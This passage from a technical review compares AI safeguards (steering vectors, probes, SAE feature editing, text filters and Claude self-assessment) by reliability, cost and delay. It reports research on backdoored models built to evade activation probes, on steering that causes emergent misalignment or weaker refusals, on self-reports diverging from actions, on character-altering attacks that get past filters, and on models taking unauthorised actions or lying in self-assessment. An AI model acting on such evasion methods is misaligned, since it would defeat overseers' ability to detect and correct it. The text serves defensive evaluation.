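At a strength of 5, the output is 3. At 10, it is 8 − 12 = −4, so doubling the strength reverses the effect. Adding two vectors together can have equally unexpected effects. A unit that computes ReLU(a + b − 1.5), where a and b are the strengths of the two vectors, outputs 0 when only one is present at a strength of 1, but 0.5 when both are.

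Hewitt anticipates the objection that his trained vectors are unnatural, since training can find directions unrelated to the features a network uses. He replies that difference-in-means vectors and SAE features are no more natural. The mean of many activations in a space with thousands of dimensions is also odd, and trained vectors steer better. He accepts that some definition of naturalness may exclude his counterexamples, and invites anyone who disagrees with him to provide one.

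The reply is convincing as advice to developers, since those who want the best performance will use trained vectors. It is less convincing as evidence about how networks normally represent concepts. Hewitt searched for vectors with these properties, so his results show that such vectors exist but not that they are common.

A vector could be defined as natural if the model itself adds it to the residual stream, as each neuron does with its output vector. Shone and Dunlap found that these vectors steer about as well as trained ones, so a developer who used only these might not lose much. Hewitt's experiments don't address whether they also behave more predictably as the strength increases. Even natural vectors would not guarantee reliability, since the reversals that Tan and colleagues found came from difference-in-means vectors, which count as natural under the objection.

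Even a vector that steers successfully may not represent the concept it is named after. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla broke steering vectors for 950 concepts down into SAE features and looked for the feature whose label matched the concept. Across four steering methods and five layers of a small Gemma 2 model, the matching feature was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, which is no better than chance. Wrong feature labels could explain some of these failures, since many of the concepts come from AxBench.

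### A failed attempt to switch off backdoors

A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a certain phrase. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion weights. More than 9,000 models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, which means someone has removed their refusal direction. Individuals upload most of these models, and their weights all differ from the originals, so a user has no easy way to tell whether someone has also added a backdoor.

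Anthropic had published a method for detecting backdoored behaviour with a simple probe. Harabor and colleagues built a probe direction from the six questions in that work and steered with it, but it did no better than random directions. They also found no single steering intervention that switched off the backdoor across a family of models without breaking the models.

A strong enough push in almost any direction disrupts what a model does, including its backdoor, so without the comparison with random directions, the researchers might have mistaken general damage to the model for success. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user worried about a backdoor doesn't know the trigger.

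An attacker could make the task even harder. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* describes backdoors trained so that the model's activations on triggered inputs match those of a clean model. There would then be little difference in the activations for a probe to detect or for a developer to use in building a steering vector.

Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice tests can miss damage that steering does to written answers. A likely reason is that the model has to get only one token right to answer a multiple-choice question, while a written answer takes hundreds of good tokens in a row, and each mistake becomes part of the input for the tokens after it. Many of the side-effect figures for steering come from MMLU, which is multiple-choice, so they may understate the damage.

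### What a model says and what it does

Asking a steered model about itself is an even weaker test. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, steered four open models with 7 to 8 billion weights towards taking risks or avoiding them. They measured behaviour with two gambling games from psychology, in which a player turns over cards or pumps up a balloon for a growing reward and loses by going too far. For self-reports, they used one questionnaire about general personality and another about willingness to take specific risks.

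The researchers built vectors with nine methods, which fall into four groups. They also steered each model with eight random directions, and counted an effect as real only if it lay more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average random effect. The table gives the median effect, measured in the same standard deviations.

| Source of the vector | Effect on choices | Effect on questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
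| Instructions to take risks in the game | 6.2 | 33.4 (specific risks), 6.9 (personality) |
| The model's own choices in the game | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of people who take risks | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| General personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Vectors built from descriptions of people changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire, but changed the choices in none of 40. A developer who built such a vector and then asked the model whether it had become more cautious would get a misleading answer.

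Only the vectors built from instructions changed both what the models said and what they did, and their effect on choices came largely from an incidental feature of the instructions. For example, an instruction to flip as many cards as possible is about risk, but also about picking large numbers. After Kocielnik and colleagues removed twelve directions for cues like this from the vectors, the instruction vectors kept 32% of their effect on choices, while the vectors built from the model's own choices kept 74%. But own-choice vectors built from one game kept only 7% of their effect when tried on the other. The researchers tested nine methods and found no general disposition towards risk that governed both what the models said and what they did.

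Because the two kinds of direction are largely separate, they can also work against each other. Kocielnik and colleagues combined a vector that affects choices with the reverse of one that affects self-reports. Choices and self-reports then moved in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. A model could therefore describe itself as more cautious while taking more risks, which an auditor who relied on questionnaires would miss.

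The study covers only one trait, and its games involve single decisions, not long tasks with tools. A trait such as sycophancy occurs in the reply itself, so the usual persona-vector pipeline, which scores written answers, measures it directly. For traits that show in an agent's actions, such as recklessness with a company's files, a developer would have to measure the actions.

### Steering that makes a model less safe

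Steering with a vector derived from one narrow kind of bad example can cause emergent misalignment, just as fine-tuning on such examples can. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) found that a vector derived from training on insecure code made Qwen3.5-27B give harmful answers in all 16 categories of request they tested, most of which had nothing to do with code. The effect grew as steering got stronger, then shrank as the text became incoherent. It also varied a good deal between models and layers.

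These vectors came from deliberately bad training data, but steering with a harmless purpose can also weaken safety. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, steering in random directions raised the share of harmful requests that models answered from 0% to between 1% and 13%, and steering with harmless SAE features had a comparable effect. Cao and colleagues cite work by Xiong and colleagues in which vectors that enforced an output format made jailbreaks more successful. Developers who steer a model only to change its tone or format therefore still need to repeat its safety tests.

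### Limiting collateral damage

Most steering methods treat a change to an activation as equally costly in every direction. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, propose a method called COAST that tries to avoid the costly directions. It scales the activation h and the target direction d to length one, then looks for a new activation x that meets two conditions:

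‖x‖ = 1 and d·x = α

Here α is the wanted cosine similarity between the new activation and the target direction. Many activations meet both conditions, and COAST looks for the one that minimises

damage = (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

Ideally, the damage would be the average squared change along every meaningful direction other than the target. Nobody can list all of those directions, so Nguyen and colleagues estimate Σ by averaging the matrix hhᵀ over activations on ordinary text. Changes along directions that the model uses strongly then count as more damaging. They considered using an SAE's features instead, but this would require a good SAE for every model and layer, and their simple version would ignore how often features occur together.

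For example, let d = (1, 0, 0), h = (0, 0.6, 0.8) and α = 0.6, and suppose that changing the second number does nine times as much damage as changing either of the others by the same amount. Rotating h straight towards d gives (0.6, 0.48, 0.64), and the damage is 0.36 + 9 × 0.0144 + 0.0256, or about 0.52. COAST gives roughly (0.6, 0.57, 0.56), which is just as close to d but keeps the second number almost unchanged, so the damage falls to about 0.43. The software then scales the result back to the activation's original length.

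Nguyen and colleagues tested COAST by steering four models against refusal, so a higher rate of harmful answers means more effective steering. They measured the models' ability on six benchmarks with 100 questions each. At equal steering success, models steered with COAST were up to 20% more accurate than models steered with ordinary vector addition. The table compares COAST with simple rotation towards the target, with results averaged over a range of steering strengths.

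| Model | Steering success: rotation | Steering success: COAST | Accuracy: rotation | Accuracy: COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52.7% | 54.8% | 60.1% | 60.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.7% | 52.1% | 66.0% | 65.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.3% | 19.5% | 71.9% | 72.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 7.6% | 6.9% | 71.4% | 71.4% |

Rotation does almost as well as COAST, so most of COAST's advantage over ordinary addition probably comes from keeping the activation's length the same, and little from estimating which directions are harmful. COAST's only consistent gain is on school mathematics, where the model has to write out its working. It scored 0.3 to 2.3 points higher there on all four models. It slowed the models by 0.9% to 4% compared with no steering, and by less than 1.5% compared with rotation.

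On Qwen, the damage measure had a correlation stronger than −0.9 with accuracy on every benchmark. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that it reliably predicts lost performance. But they varied the steering strength for these figures, and stronger steering both increases the measured damage and lowers accuracy. A simpler measure, such as the size of the change, might predict accuracy about as well.

COAST reduces a vector's side effects, but it can't correct a vector that points in the wrong direction. It applies to whatever text the developer chooses to steer, whereas conditional methods such as CAST limit damage by leaving most harmless requests unsteered. A developer could use both.

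### Requirements for reliable use

Before relying on steering as a safeguard, a developer should meet seven requirements:

1. Show that the direction causes the behaviour. Accurate detection is not enough, since the direction that Harabor and colleagues took from a backdoor probe was useless for switching backdoors off. The developer should add the direction, remove it and measure what the model then does. For an agent, this means measuring its actions and not its answers to a questionnaire.

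2. Set the strength separately for each model and test the whole range in use. The useful clamping values for SAE features were several times lower on Llama 3.1 than on Phi-3, and Hewitt's vector shows that the behaviour itself can change with strength. This matters even more when the strength depends on the activations, as in Wang and colleagues' version of GPT-6 Astra's edit, because unfamiliar text could then produce a strength that nobody has tested. A cap on the strength would prevent that.

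3. Test free-form replies and unfamiliar prompts, and count the cases that get worse. Averages hid the 29% to 43% of questions that moved the wrong way, and multiple-choice tests can miss damage to written answers. The prompts should include some that push the model strongly towards the unwanted behaviour, because vectors tend to transfer less well to those.

4. Compare the vector with several random directions of the same strength. Random directions can disrupt a backdoor or weaken refusals, so a change from the normal model is weak evidence that the chosen direction matters. One random direction is too few to show how much such effects vary, which is why Kocielnik and colleagues used eight per model.

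5. Measure side effects on both ability and safety. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* warns that steering often degrades performance considerably, and that many studies either don't measure this or use tests that underestimate it. It recommends small versions of standard benchmarks, along with a check on how well the steered model predicts high-quality text. Neither would reveal weaker refusals, so the developer also needs to test harmful requests.

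6. Repeat the tests after every model update. Ordinary fine-tuning can undo much of an intervention's effect, as Glass and colleagues found. Steering may also become less effective as models improve. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* compares weak steering to an intrusive thought, which people usually don't act on, and suggests that more capable models may likewise resist it. This is an analogy, not an experimental result, but repeated tests would show whether it is right.

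7. Prepare a fallback for when steering fails. Even constant steering towards refusal left Danube 3 answering some harmful prompts. An operator can run a text filter on the steered reply and, if the filter flags it, block the reply or send the request to another model. If the steered text breaks down on a harmless request, the software can discard it and generate the answer again without steering, provided that the filter checks the new reply as well.

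## Cost, delay and coverage compared

A fallback like this can mean running a second check and sometimes generating the answer twice. Operators need to know how much each safeguard adds to the computing bill and to users' waiting time. A safeguard's cost can be a poor guide to its delay. A text filter running on its own chip can add a tenth to the bill without delaying replies, while a probe that needs almost no arithmetic can slow every reply.

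### Arithmetic for a 70-billion-weight model

Llama 3.3 70B has 70 billion weights, 80 layers and 8,192 numbers in each activation. A transformer performs about two operations per weight for each token (a multiplication and an addition), so a model of this size performs about 140 billion operations per token.

| Safeguard | Extra operations per token | Share of the model's computation |
|---|---|---|
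| Text filter with 8 billion weights, on all traffic | 16 billion | 11% |
| Linear probe on all 80 layers | 1.3 million | 0.001% |
| Cascade: the probe, then the filter for 5.5% of traffic | 0.88 billion | 0.6% |
| One steering vector at one layer | 8,192 | 0.000006% |
| SAE with 65,536 features at one layer: encoding | 1.07 billion | 0.8% |
| The same SAE: dense decoding | 1.07 billion | 0.8% |

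The probe reads 80 × 8,192 = 655,360 numbers and needs two operations for each. When Cunningham and colleagues tried their production system, the probe escalated 5.5% of Claude traffic. The filter accounts for nearly all of the cascade's computation.

An SAE requires a lot of computation only when reading all its features. Clamping one feature in the simplest kind of SAE takes about 33,000 operations. SAEs that keep only the 32 largest numbers need the whole encoder, because finding the largest requires computing them all. Their decoder then adds only 32 vectors, which takes almost no computation. Encoding the activations at all 80 layers would add about 61% to the computation.

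### What the arithmetic leaves out

The cascade figure is based on the filter reading only 5.5% of the tokens. In a long conversation it may have to read far more, because a message often makes sense only with everything before it. Suppose a conversation has 20 turns of 1,000 tokens, the probe escalates each turn with a probability of 5.5%, and the filter rereads the conversation from the beginning each time. On average, the filter then reads 11,550 tokens per conversation instead of 1,100, and the cascade adds 6.6% instead of 0.6%. Storing the filter's earlier work would reduce this overhead but use more memory.

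Memory also affects speed. To generate a token, the chip must fetch the model's weights, about 140 gigabytes if each takes two bytes, and it often spends longer fetching them than calculating. So some extra arithmetic adds no time in practice. But a tiny operation can take much longer than its arithmetic alone would, because the chip needs time to start it and move its data. The count of two operations per weight also leaves out the part of attention that grows with the length of the conversation.

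These figures exclude training, labelling and engineering. A steering vector may take minutes to build. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) spent about 15 minutes on one chip preparing the method in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* for seven tasks, though they also had to search for good settings for each. Reflection AI's developers used about a million labelled passages and had to modify two serving engines. For a small operator, such work may cost more than the computation it saves.

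### When a text filter delays the reply

*Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) estimates the wait with an external safeguard by adding up the separate stages:

total wait = prompt filter + model + reply filter + 2 × network delay

The delays add up if each stage waits for the one before. But an operator can start the prompt filter and the model together and hold back the first token until the filter finishes. Suppose the filter takes 70 milliseconds and the model takes 300 to read the prompt. Running them in parallel takes 300 milliseconds instead of 370, so the filter adds no delay. A filter that took 400 milliseconds would add 100. The operator pays for the model to read prompts that the filter then blocks, but this costs little when harmful requests are rare.

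Running the filter first speeds up refusals but slows down answers to harmless requests. The blogger zihaoliu, in *Quantifying the Safety Tax*, tested NeMo Guardrails, a library that calls a language model to check the input, generate the answer and check the output. Openly harmful requests took 1,638 milliseconds, compared with 1,756 with a written instruction alone, because the input check usually ended them early. Harmless requests took about 600 to 960 milliseconds longer. Across all prompts, the median rose by 443 milliseconds, which was not statistically significant, while the number of tokens per request rose by 65%. Half the prompts were attacks, so the median understates the delay for ordinary traffic. The requests also ran one at a time, 40 seconds apart, so the results are weak evidence of the delay on a busy service.

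An output filter can delay the reply, which users expect to read while the model is writing it. If the filter needs the complete reply, and the model writes 500 tokens at 50 per second, the user waits ten seconds before seeing any text. Cunningham and colleagues' exchange classifier checks the reply in batches of tokens during generation. With batches of 25 tokens, the first words would appear about half a second late, plus the time for the check. The operator could also show each token immediately and cut the reply off if the filter flags it, but the user would already have read the start.

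Writing an explanation takes longer than returning a label, so a filter should return the label first. *RealGuard* (2026) reports that text classifiers with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights took 29, 50 and 68 milliseconds to return a label, and that an optional written explanation took another 218 to 245 milliseconds. *Protect* (2025) describes a filter that streams its label first, so the system can block or release a message while the filter writes the explanation to the log.

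### When a probe delays the reply

A probe scores the prompt as the model reads it, so the prompt's score is ready before the reply begins. During the reply, each token's score comes one step late, because the model computes a token's activations only while it works out the next token. An operator who wants to check every token before showing it therefore has to delay the output by one token, or about 20 milliseconds at 50 tokens per second.

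Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, timed probes and text classifiers on the same consumer graphics card. Classifiers with 7 to 9 billion weights took 50 to 90 milliseconds. A probe took 26 milliseconds when the software had to run a model just for the probe, and 4 milliseconds when the model was already running for the user.

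These times come from unloaded machines, whereas Reflection AI's probe added about 100 milliseconds on a busy server. The delay from text filters varies even more, from 4 to 1,430 milliseconds per turn in measurements by Albrethsen and colleagues cited in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, so whether a probe is faster depends on which filter it replaces.

### Steering, batches and cached prompts

Feng and colleagues measured how much three steering methods slow down Gemma 2 9B on one Nvidia H100 chip. ITI adds vectors to selected attention heads (the parallel parts of an attention step), SADI rescales the activations of selected heads, and their own method, AUSteer, rescales at most 100 individual numbers.

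| Method | Time per sample | Total for seven tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.45 s | 53 min 12 s |
| AUSteer | 0.46 s | 54 min 41 s |
| SADI | 0.47 s | 55 min 5 s |
| ITI | 0.50 s | 59 min 29 s |

Steering added 3% to 12% to the total time, though it added far less than 0.001% to the model's arithmetic. The extra time probably comes from interrupting the model's normal run to start many small operations, and better software could reduce it. On a compressed version of Llama 3.3 70B, AUSteer increased the time for one test by 3.5%, from 3 minutes 46 seconds to 3 minutes 54 seconds. None of the methods needed extra memory on Gemma.

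All the Gemma tests handled one request at a time. A commercial server handles many together in a *batch*, so it fetches the weights once for all of them. Steering fits easily into a batch if every request gets the same vector. Conditional steering needs a different addition for each request, with zeros for requests that don't need steering. This still takes little arithmetic, but the software has to keep matching each vector to the right request as requests join and leave the batch. Fast servers also fix the sequence of operations in advance, so they must include the steering step even when no request needs it.

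Steering is harder to combine with cached prompts. For each token it has read, the model stores the vectors that later attention steps will need in a *key-value (KV) cache*. Many requests to a company's chatbot begin with the same long instructions, so the server can read them once and reuse the cache. Steering the model at layer 40 while it reads those instructions changes the cached vectors in every later layer, so they no longer match a cache made without steering.

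Suppose the instructions are 10,000 tokens long. Recomputing the second half of the layers takes as much arithmetic as generating 5,000 tokens, or ten replies of 500 tokens. The server can store a steered copy of the cache for reuse, but it needs a separate copy for each vector and strength, and it has to label each copy with both. If it identifies caches only by their text, it could use a steered copy for a request that should not be steered.

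Steering only the reply, as CAST does, keeps the ordinary cache usable. But this can weaken the steering's effect, as it did when Herbster and colleagues steered Llama towards honesty.

Probes have a related problem because the KV cache does not contain the activations that most probes read. For a probe to cover cached text, the server has to store the probe's running score with the cache and recompute it whenever the developer retrains the probe.

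Standard serving software may not provide access to a model's internals. *The Model's Tell* (2026), which studies attacks that extract a model's hidden instructions, tried to run two earlier detectors in vLLM, but the default interface did not expose the internal signals they needed. The paper's own detector avoids this problem by adding a short piece of text after the prompt, reusing the KV cache, and giving the probabilities of the added tokens to a small classifier. This took 10.34 milliseconds with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

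### Self-assessment

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, Anthropic, October 2026) describes a safeguard that relies on the same saving. It adds a short instruction after each of Claude's replies to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, and gives a one-sentence reason.

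Self-assessment is a middle option between a text filter and a probe. The verdict is written text, but it draws on computation the model has already done. According to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese press account, self-assessment adds less than 2% to the computation on real traffic. That is plausible, because if a turn adds 2,000 new tokens to a conversation and the instruction and verdict take 40, the extra is about 2%. An 8-billion-weight filter would add 11% to the computation of the 70-billion-weight model above.

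At a false-positive rate of 1%, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they don't account for harmful conversations that both systems missed. Claude also learned from assessments written by a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and may miss the same kinds of harm as that model.

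Detection improves with model size. 凤凰网 reports that across four sizes, the share of harmful conversations caught at a 1% false-positive rate rose from about 16% to 96%. The top figure is well above Fable 5's 78%, so the two tests probably used different data. Self-assessment also caught kinds of harm missing from its training data. It still caught at least 80% of fraud cases after Anthropic removed all the examples of fraud. An operator has much less reason to expect this from a probe trained on one kind of harm.

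The drawback is that Claude assesses the conversation only after it has answered. Anthropic could hold the reply back until the assessment is done, but when self-assessment was tested as a live block, attacks still succeeded 54% of the time, compared with 79% without it. 凤凰网 says this is because attackers who see a block can rephrase and try again.

Another weakness, according to O’Shei (2026) in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, is that a model persuaded by a jailbreak to answer must then judge the conversation with the jailbreak still in it. A separate filter may understand less, but the attacker has not been trying to persuade it. Both explanations fit the result, and O’Shei expects companies to keep independent checks too. The concern is greater when the model itself misbehaves. Self-assessment has recorded cases in which Claude took actions that users had not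 authorised, but a model that deceives its user could also lie in its assessment.

Anthropic therefore uses self-assessment to find accounts to investigate. Each night, its software groups the flags by organisation, and accounts with several serious flags in a day go to a review team. Grouping makes a 1% false-positive rate more manageable. If false flags occurred at random, a harmless account with 20 conversations a day would get three or more on only about one day in a thousand. In practice they cluster, because some users, such as professional security testers, ask suspicious questions all day. Anthropic can describe their authorised work in the assessment instruction, so that Claude flags only what falls outside it.

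The system has found large-scale misuse that other methods missed. 凤凰网 reports more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single API customer, and a group that used Claude Code to automate romance and investment scams. Such operations run over many conversations, so catching them after the first few still prevents harm. But if a single answer gives someone a missing step towards a weapon, flagging it that night is too late to keep the information from them.

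### What each method covers

| Method | What it can detect | What it can change | Access needed | Updating a policy | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text filter | Harm that shows in the text | Whether the user gets the reply | Text only | Easy if prompted; otherwise retrain | A harmful reply gets through, or a harmless one is blocked |
| Probe | Labelled kinds of harm that the model represents | Whether the user gets the reply | Activations | Label new examples and retrain | As for a text filter, and often after a model update |
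| Cascade | What both stages recognise | Whether the user gets the reply | Activations and text | Change both stages | The first stage misses a case, and the second never receives it |
| Steering | Nothing, unless it has a condition | Tone, persona, honesty, refusal | Ability to change activations | Build and test a new vector | A strange, worse or opposite answer, with no alarm |
| Feature editing | Concepts with a reliable feature | As for steering | As for steering, plus an SAE | Find and test another feature | Changes on subjects unrelated to the label |
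| Weight training | Nothing that an operator can read | The model's default behaviour | Weights and training software | Train and test again | Suppressed behaviour returns under attack or after more training |

A text filter works with rented models, and a company that uses models from several suppliers can put one filter in front of all of them. A filter can also act before the model has read anything, an advantage that *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) points out and that no other method in the table has.

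That independence is also a weakness, because the filter and the model may interpret the same input differently. *Safety Beyond the Interface* cites studies in which attacks using altered characters got past some commercial filters up to 100% of the time. Such an attack works if the model can still interpret the text and the filter can't. A probe uses the model's own interpretation, so this mismatch should matter less.

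Probes can also work well with few training examples. Llorente-Saguer fitted directions to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts for each of 12 small models. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the directions caught 80% of harmful prompts on average, while a text classifier with 9 billion weights caught 30%. The test was fairly easy for the directions, since it used single English prompts, some from the same collections as the training examples.

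The same experiments show that a change to the model can sharply reduce detection. When Llorente-Saguer applied the direction from the base version of Gemma 3 to the chat version, detection was 17.5%, compared with 75.1% for a direction fitted to the chat version. In the other three model families, the loss was at most about 7 percentage points. Chat training changes a model more than a routine update does, but the operator can't know in advance whether the loss will be large or small. A probe that has stopped working still produces scores, so only a new test with labelled examples will reveal the problem.

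Changing the policy in a cascade can require a new probe as well as new filter instructions. Suppose an operator has a cyber-misuse probe in front of a prompted text filter and wants to cover biological weapons as well. Adding a paragraph to the filter's instructions takes minutes, but the probe will still pass most biology requests as harmless, so the filter will never receive them. Until a new probe is ready, the operator has to send all biology traffic to the filter, which costs more.

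A filter or probe produces a score that an operator can log, count and use as grounds for suspending an account. Always-on steering vectors and weight training change the answer without producing such a record, so the operator can't tell how many people tried to misuse the model. Conditional steering can log each time its condition is met. Exempting one customer from weight training requires a second copy of the model, unless the trained changes are kept as a separate addition to the weights that the software can turn off.
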